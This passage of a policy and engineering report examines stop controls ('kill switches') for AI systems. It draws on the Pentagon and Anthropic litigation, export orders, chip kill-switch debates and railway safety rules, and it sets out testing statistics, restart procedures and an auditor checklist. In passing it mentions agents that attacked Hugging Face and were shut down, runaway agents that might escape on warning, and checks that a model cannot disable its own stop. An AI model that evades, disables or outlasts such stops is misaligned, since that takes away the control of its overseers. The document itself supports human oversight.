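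The final rulings also went opposite ways. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that a court in California ruled for Anthropic in late August, finding that the first designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government told the appeals court a few days later that this ruling was irrelevant to the second designation, which it called a distinct action. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. HSF Kramer reported that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

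The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a government can have a genuine security worry and still act on it out of spite. But the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any company that updates or hosts a model. If the AI Kill Switch Act passed, a company might be legally required to maintain a stop control and lose defence work under a different law for having it.

For a military customer, the obvious compromise is to run a copy of the model on its own computers and control the stop command itself. The supplier then couldn't shut the model down in the middle of an operation. But the supplier also couldn't stop the model if it discovered a dangerous fault, so the military would have to do its own monitoring.

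### Depending on another country's switch

The export-control order of June 2026, which took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline worldwide, alarmed politicians across Europe. The French member of parliament Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a "kill switch", and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the order was probably not aimed at Europe. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, and Americans lost access too. The order named foreigners because export law does, and the government had no other law it could use as quickly. Its emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to banning a product. Christakis still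 objects to sorting users by nationality, since the order covered a French hospital's security staff but not an American criminal.

This argument is convincing about the government's motive in June. It is less reassuring about the future, because the quickest tool available can cut off foreigners while leaving Americans connected. If Anthropic collects data on its users' nationality, as its privacy policy now allows, the next such order could do what the Europeans feared, whatever its purpose. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real, since one government's decision was enough to take the models away from everybody.

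Some customers may respond by choosing models that nobody can withdraw. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, report that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. A Japanese company promised advanced capability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser also note that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. The order can't explain most of that rise, which began long before June. Training a model also takes much longer than a day, so the order affected at most the timing and advertising of the new models.

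Their argument that the order damaged trust is still plausible, and it matters for safety because a customer who downloads a model's weights to keep the US government from stopping it also keeps every other outside party from doing so, even when a stop is justified. A hospital or bank abroad would do better to keep a second supplier from another country and a tested way of switching to it.

### Stop functions in AI chips

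A kill switch inside AI chips could stop a model that its developer no longer controls. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Some American experts and officials also wanted the chips to have a kill switch. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip it sold there.

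Nvidia refused to build a kill switch. Its chief security officer, David Reber, said on 5 August that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a built-in switch is a flaw that hackers will eventually find, creates a single point of failure, and would destroy trust in American technology. Supporters had compared the switch to the feature that lets people lock a lost phone. Reber answered that the phone's owner controls that feature, whereas a chip's owner could not remove the switch. He likened it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, which is close to what happened in Austin.

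Nvidia's point about a single failure holds up, though it had a commercial reason to make it, because it also wanted to keep selling chips in China. Suppose 1,000 companies each have their own switch, with a 1 per cent chance of misuse in a year. On average, ten companies lose service each year, and their customers can go elsewhere. If one master switch for all 1,000 has the same 1 per cent chance, the average is still ten companies a year, but nothing happens for decades and then all 1,000 stop on the same day, leaving customers with nowhere to go. A master switch would also attract more capable attackers, so its chance of misuse would probably be higher.

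Reber's objection is weaker against a control that belongs to the owner. A data-centre operator can already cut the power to its own machines, and a finer control would let it stop them with less damage. Nvidia itself later announced optional software that helps operators check where their chips are and how they are running, but it does not include remote shutdown.

### Rail rules against tampering

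After the 1987 collision at Chase, where someone had muted a warning whistle in the locomotive, Congress ordered a federal ban on tampering with railway safety devices. The resulting rule covers locomotive equipment that keeps the driver alert or enforces signals, as well as the recorders that show what the driver did. Anyone who wilfully disables such a device, or knowingly runs a train with one that someone else has disabled, may be fined and barred from safety-related work. The railroad is liable too. A separate provision sets out when staff may lawfully switch a device off, so a mechanic with a good reason doesn't have to do it secretly.

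An AI law could copy all of this for stop controls and their logs. It would also need to ban hidden stops, which the railway rule doesn't do. The alleged Newag locks added a stop that the trains' owners didn't know about, without disabling any safety device.

### Safeguards and what they cost in time

**Narrow scope** would have limited the damage in Austin. One employee's login could reach all 1,100 customers, though few employees probably needed access to any but their own. If the dealer had restricted each login to 50 customers, the intruder could have disabled at most 50 cars before stealing another password. Limits like this don't delay a stop if the company sets them in advance, but officials need more time if they have to work out the narrowest order during an emergency. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had a duty to try less intrusive measures first and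 that the department could simply have stopped buying the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

**Written reasons** make it harder to disguise a stop as a fault. A train that displayed "locked after 21 days out of use" would have exposed the alleged Newag scheme on the first day. Written reasons also let the other side respond to the case for the stop. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) says that it received a determination dated 3 March on 19 March. It had already gone to court on 9 March. A few sentences take minutes to write, and in an emergency they could follow the stop within an hour.

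**Automatic expiry** does not slow a stop, but it is easy to evade. The date lock on the Polish train released on 1 December and engaged again on 21 December. A rule on expiry therefore needs to limit repeats of the same stop without new evidence. Expiry would have been more useful in the Pentagon dispute, where the government would have had to justify its designation again in May if it had lapsed after 60 days.

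Requiring **two approvals** is worth the delay mainly for stops that affect many people. Suppose the Austin dealer normally immobilised no more than five cars a day, and the system required a second person's approval for any beyond that. Over five days, the intruder could then have disabled only 25 cars instead of more than 100, without any delay to the dealer's ordinary work. The second person must also be independent. Two managers at a train manufacturer might both approve locking out a competitor, so the second approval should come from the train's owner.

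**Tamper-proof logs** helped the police in Austin, because the records were on another company's computers where the intruder couldn't erase them. A company can get similar protection by chaining its entries with a hash function, the one-way calculation used for the changing railway keys. Each entry gets a code

*c*ₙ = H(*entry*ₙ, *c*ₙ₋₁)

that depends on the entry and on the code before it. Anyone who alters entry 40 changes its code and every later one. If an outsider receives the latest code each hour, the company can't rewrite older entries without the outsider noticing. This takes milliseconds. A log prevents misuse only if somebody reads it, though, and for five days nobody at the dealer seems to have done so.

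**Notice to users** would have shortened those five days. If each driver had received a message saying that the dealer had immobilised the car, with a number to call, the first few calls from people who were up to date with their payments would have revealed the problem. The message can go out with the stop. If the stop is aimed at a criminal or a runaway agent that could use the warning to escape, the notice should wait until the system has halted.

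**Later review** doesn't delay the stop, but it has to be quick to be of much use. The law behind the second Pentagon designation lets a company petition the appeals court within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic petitioned within days. The court took 200 days to decide, although its judges had agreed in April that the matter was urgent.

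**Compensation** can discourage careless stops, but it can also discourage justified ones. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI system is harming people elsewhere. A justified stop would prevent $1 million of harm, and a mistaken one would cost $50,000. Stopping is clearly right, because the expected benefit is $300,000 and the expected cost is $35,000. But if the hospital must pay for mistakes and gains nothing when it is right, it expects to lose $35,000 by stopping the system. A public or industry fund should therefore pay for honest mistakes, while a government or manufacturer that stops a system for its own advantage should pay from its own budget. Under this rule, Newag would owe money for each stranded train if a court found that it had installed the locks.

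**Penalties for false commands** should also spare people who make honest mistakes. Britain's Regulation of Railways Act 1868 required long-distance trains to have a way for passengers to alert the crew, and fined anyone up to £5 for using it "without reasonable and sufficient cause". A passenger who smelled smoke and was mistaken would not be fined. A similar rule might deter someone from putting a cone on a taxi for fun, but it would do little to deter a committed protester and nothing to deter a person as ill as the man on the oil train. An unclear rule would also delay legitimate commands, because people would hesitate while deciding whether their cause was sufficient.

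### Whether to have the power at all

The argument against any stop power is that all these safeguards can fail. The Austin attack was possible only because the dealer had installed the boxes, and the Polish trains would have left the workshop on time if their software had contained no lock. A government that wants to punish a company can write reasons, find two officials to sign them and keep the system stopped while a slow court reviews the order.

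Having no power to stop a system also does harm, as Knight Capital's losses and the many unchecked incidents in Perez's study suggest. Those cases can't show whether misuse of the power does more harm than its absence, because nobody keeps a comparable count of misused stops. A stop disguised as a fault may never be discovered, and in Poland specialists needed months to uncover one.

A developer can already stop a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable in one evening, and no law had required it to build the means. Without a stop law, the government can still coerce companies through other laws, as it did with procurement law in March and export law in June. A statute that names who decides, sets a standard of proof and provides quick review would probably leave less room for abuse than those laws did, though it would also make shutdown orders more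 routine.

The objection is much stronger where nobody can stop the system today. A switch in every chip would create a new target, and whoever controlled the switch could stop hospitals and power companies in dozens of countries. Such a switch might still be justified if AI systems became so dangerous that every other stop was likely to fail. Until then, requiring stop controls from the companies that run models and agents makes more sense, because a misused command would reach fewer people.

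## Testing the stop and allowing a restart

A company has to test its stop control because people rarely use it and may not notice it is broken until they need it. Knight Capital disabled the counter that should have halted its old trading program and didn't find out for seven years.

### Tests before departure

Railroads test their automatic stops often. Under the US rules in the eCFR, a railroad must test the train stop or train control equipment on a locomotive every day or within 24 hours before each trip, unless it does a more thorough periodic test at least every two months. Otherwise the periodic test is due every 92 days. The railroad must also test the equipment when the locomotive leaves its first terminal, for example by running it over a test circuit. Whoever does this departure test must certify it in writing and post the certificate in the cab. If a crew skips a test, as the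 Conrail crew did before the collision at Chase, others can notice that the certificate is missing.

Railroads must test trackside devices at least every six months. If one stops working properly, staff must hold its signal at the most restrictive indication until someone repairs it. Most valves that could disable the automatic brake must carry a seal, presumably so inspectors can see whether anyone has used them.

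Frequent tests limit how long a hidden fault can last. Suppose a stop control breaks once every two years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. With a test every 92 days, the control is out of order about 6 per cent of the time. Daily tests cut that to less than 0.1 per cent, while yearly tests raise it to more than 20 per cent. Software updates can break a stop control, so an AI company should also test it after every update.

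A test can be dangerous if it disables something people rely on. US federal regulations (eCFR) require railroads to protect the trains and track workers that depend on positive train control before interfering with it for a test. An ambulance service would likewise need dispatchers ready to take over before it tested the stop on its AI system.

Tests in easy conditions also prove little. In its September 2026 advisory on restricted speed, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) was concerned that railroads were doing too few representative tests of whether crews could stop within half the distance they could see. It recommended more tests of trains following others into occupied track, and checking the results against video and the locomotive's event recorder where practicable. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it tested stops only on idle agents at quiet times.

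### What railroads report when PTC fails

Railroads that host PTC must report on its performance every quarter. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Report of PTC System Performance*, the form they fill in, covers four kinds of event:

- *initialisation failures*, when PTC doesn't start
- *cut-outs*, when a person or the system itself disables PTC during a trip
- *malfunctions*, when some part of PTC fails to do its job
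- *enforcements*, when PTC brakes a train

Railroads must also report the number of scheduled start-ups and the miles that trains ran under PTC, which lets the Federal Railroad Administration calculate rates. The law would have let the agency accept less frequent reports, but it decided to keep them quarterly (Federal Railroad Administration, *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance*, 2024). In March 2024, it also introduced a standard form for reporting errors and malfunctions that affect safety (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024).

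The Federal Railroad Administration's count of 1,130 initialisation failures for 2023 covers only causes such as servers and radio links. It leaves out faults in a train's own equipment, so the full total was higher. The failure rate depends on how often railroads started PTC that year. If they did so 5,000 times a day, which is only a guess, about one start in 1,600 failed. The agency expected about 1,100 such failures a year in future, so it evidently didn't think the remaining faults would soon disappear, although the system had been complete for three years.

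Most of these failures probably disrupted the timetable more than they reduced safety, since a train whose PTC won't start generally has to stay at the terminal. A low failure rate would show that PTC is usually available, but the agency needs the figures on malfunctions and enforcements to tell whether it brakes in time.

Good figures also depend on measuring how reliable a system is and how often it stops things unnecessarily. The Amtrak Office of Inspector General's *Amtrak Expects Positive Train Control will be Interoperable with Other Railroads* (2020) found that Amtrak could not fully measure the reliability of its PTC system in December 2020, shortly before the deadline for having PTC in place everywhere it was required. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* (2026) notes that PTC can significantly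 disrupt operations when it stops or slows trains unnecessarily, and describes tools for estimating the cost.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require an AI company to count how often its stop control fails, and the proposed act wouldn't require drills. Standards might cover both. McEachran reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in September 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents.

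### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a company claims that its stop works at least 99 per cent of the time. If the true reliability is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is *p*ⁿ. To make the claim with 95 per cent confidence, the company needs enough tests that a system of only 99 per cent reliability would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

*p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln *p*

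| Reliability claimed | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at four tests a year | Time at one test a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 7 years | 1 month |
| 99% | 299 | 75 years | 10 months |
| 99.5% | 598 | 150 years | 20 months |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 749 years | 8 years |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed to support a claim of 99 per cent reliability from 299 to 473. Four perfect drills in a year would support a claim of only about 47 per cent, so they can't show that the stop is reliable. They may still be very useful, because people learn from drills and a drill can expose a serious fault.

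The answer also depends on what counts as a test. The Federal Railroad Administration reported no accidents associated with the planned PTC outages it approved between 2022 and early 2024. At roughly 15 a year, that is about 30 outages, enough to support a claim that 90 per cent of them pass without an accident. But a passenger railroad runs about 1,700 trains on average during an outage lasting several days, so around 10,000 trains may have run without PTC and without an accident. Counting each train as a test would support a claim of 99.97 per cent per train. That claim overstates the evidence, because trains in the same outage share the same temporary rules and often the same weather. Failures can also come in groups, as when server outages kept several trains at their terminals at once.

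### Published drills

No AI developer seems to have published the results of a full shutdown drill. The best public evidence comes from two real stops in 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable and OpenAI shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI at first missed one model version, which a drill might have revealed.

Financial firms test more, though mostly for purposes other than stopping a system. US exchanges must test their disaster recovery plans with selected members at least once a year, which mainly shows whether trading can continue from a backup site. In the Quantum Dawn exercises, banks and exchanges rehearse their response to a simulated cyberattack. EU rules come closer to requiring a shutdown drill. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their continuity arrangements every year, and those arrangements must let them shut down a trading program without disrupting the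 market.

The video company Netflix uses a program called Chaos Monkey, which it has published, to shut down some of its own servers at random during working hours so that engineers find out whether the service survives. An AI company could test its stop the same way.

### Getting enough evidence

A company with 1,000 agents could stop ten of them at random every day. Each agent would lose a few minutes about once every 100 days, and the company would have 3,650 tests a year, enough to support a claim that a single agent stops 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each agent stops that reliably, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 stop is only 37 per cent. After any large stop, the company therefore has to count the agents still running and have a second way to stop them, such as permissions that expire.

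The company could also send 1 per cent of its customers' requests to a separate group of servers and shut down the whole group. This would test the safe state as well as the stop, because it would show whether those customers' work passed smoothly to a backup or to people.

Staff need unannounced drills, because an expected drill shows only how fast they respond when they are ready. Someone outside the team has to know about each drill and be able to call it off. Drills should be rare compared with real alerts, or staff will start to assume that every alert is a drill.

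Timing each step separately shows where the evidence is thin. The numbers of tests below are invented.

| Step | Test | Tests a year | Claim supported by a year without failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Plant a harmless fault in one agent's work | 365 | 99.2% |
| Deciding | Send an unannounced alert to the person on call | 24 | 88% |
| Sending and checking | Send a signed test command every hour | 8,760 | 99.97% |
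| Acting | Stop ten agents a day | 3,650 | 99.9% |
| Whole chain | Stop the entire service at a quiet hour | 2 | 22% |

A test should count as a failure if a step takes longer than its allotted time. The evidence is much weaker for the human decision than for the automated steps, and running more drills to strengthen it would soon wear people out. A company that needs 99.5 per cent reliability should probably let an automatic trigger pause the system first and have people review the pause afterwards.

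The company still needs to stop everything at once occasionally, because some faults appear only then. A thousand agents reporting their last actions at the same time might overload the log server. The staff's monitoring might also depend on the model they have just switched off.

### How a train moves again

When a train brakes automatically, the rules in the eCFR require the equipment to keep the brakes on until someone operates a reset device, the train has slowed to a set speed, or the condition that triggered the braking no longer affects the train. Some train control systems then restrict the train to slow speed until the equipment detects that the condition has cleared. The driver can restart the train but can't cancel the restriction just because he thinks the line is clear.

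The stop also has to hold until someone allows a restart. On 22 June 2022, during a thunderstorm, an engineer stopped a 7,392-ton freight train on a downhill slope before a stop signal, according to a federal notice reproduced by SMART Union. About three hours later, the air brakes released by themselves and the train began to roll towards the signal. The locomotives' brakes were still on, but they couldn't hold the train on wet rail. Progressive Railroading reports that the Federal Railroad Administration advised crews not to expect air brakes to hold a train indefinitely.

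Software can also restart by itself. Cloud systems often treat any stopped program as crashed and restart it, so an agent may be working again a few seconds after someone kills it. Whoever orders a stop should check after a minute, an hour and a day that the agent is still stopped.

### A restart procedure for AI

The railway rules suggest a sequence for restarting an AI system:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Before anyone changes anything, save the model's weights, the logs, the prompts, the settings and a list of the tools the system could use. Keep a copy where the team that runs the system can't edit it.
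2. **Establish the cause.** Railroads must do this whenever a safety-critical part of PTC fails. An AI model may have no single faulty part, but staff should at least be able to reproduce the fault in the saved version. If they can't, a clean test of the new version proves little.
3. **Correct the fault and test the correction.** If the fault appeared in one task in 200, the company needs 598 clean runs to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is now rarer than that. It should also test the stop again, since the correction may have broken it.
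4. **Return in stages.** Start with a small share of the work, and write down beforehand what result would allow the next stage and what would trigger another stop.
5. **Sign the release.** Named people confirm each part of the evidence in writing.

If nobody can find the cause, the company may still be able to restore an earlier version or leave the faulty capability switched off. That might be enough for a hospital that urgently needs the rest of the service.

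Restarting in stages gives more time to respond if the correction hasn't worked. The 1,000 faulty agents in the earlier example reached the tolerable limit of 30,000 bad actions in five minutes. If only ten of them return and all are still faulty, they would take more than eight hours to reach that limit, and 100 would take 50 minutes.

Each stage also has to last long enough for the fault to appear. Ten agents take 3,600 actions in an hour. If one action in 1,000 is still bad, the chance of seeing no bad action in that hour is about 3 per cent. But an hour on a Tuesday morning wouldn't reveal a fault that occurs only when the month's invoices go out. The first stage should therefore include the conditions under which the original fault occurred, even if staff have to simulate them.

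### Who signs the release

The engineer who corrected the fault should sign for the correction, but someone else should sign for the tests, because engineers tend to trust their own repairs. A manager responsible for the service then approves the restart. Where possible, the person who ordered the stop should confirm that the danger they saw has passed. In the ambulance case, the hospital can tell whether patients are arriving on time, but it can't judge whether the map software is fixed.

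A sole right to lift the stop does little harm when the stop is as narrow as the hinge supplier's, because the furniture maker can buy hinges elsewhere. A broader stop could last too long if the only person who can lift it is ill or has left the job. An outsider with that right could demand money for the release, and an official might keep a model offline to avoid admitting a mistake. Someone under pressure from an impatient company might instead lift the stop too early. Even the railways' blue flag doesn't depend on one individual, because any worker of the same class as those who hung it may take it down.

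A reasonable rule would give the person who ordered the stop a fixed time, perhaps 48 hours, to approve the release or object in writing. After that, an independent reviewer could release the system if the evidence showed the danger had passed. For a government order, the reviewer should be a judge. If the reviewer isn't sure, the system could return at the first stage only.

### A checklist for auditors

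An auditor should ask for raw records instead of policies, and should try some of the controls without warning.

| What to check | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The company has chosen a safe state | A list of the stopped states, with the date the system last entered each one |
| Someone with authority is always available | The duty roster, and the result of the auditor's own call at three in the morning |
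| Outsiders can report harm | The time taken to answer a test report sent from an ordinary email address |
| The time limit fits the harm | The calculation, and the name of whoever outside the company accepted the tolerable harm |
| The system stops within that limit | Every timing for each step over the past year, including the slowest |
| The check accepts genuine commands and rejects forged ones | The results of one of each, sent by the auditor, and a list of cancelled keys |
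| The system stops if it loses contact | The time a test agent keeps working after the auditor disconnects it |
| The stop reaches every copy | The company's list of running copies, compared with its cloud bills |
| The model can't disable the stop | A failed attempt to change the permission check from an agent's own account |
| The stop holds | Logs from the hours after the last stop, showing no new actions |
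| The company learns from failures | The number of stops attempted, failed and unnecessary, with the date of each repair and retest |
| Misuse would come to light | The reasons recorded for recent stops, and proof that an outsider holds a copy of the log codes |
| Restarts are careful | The signed file for the last restart, with the cause, the test results and the dates of each stage |
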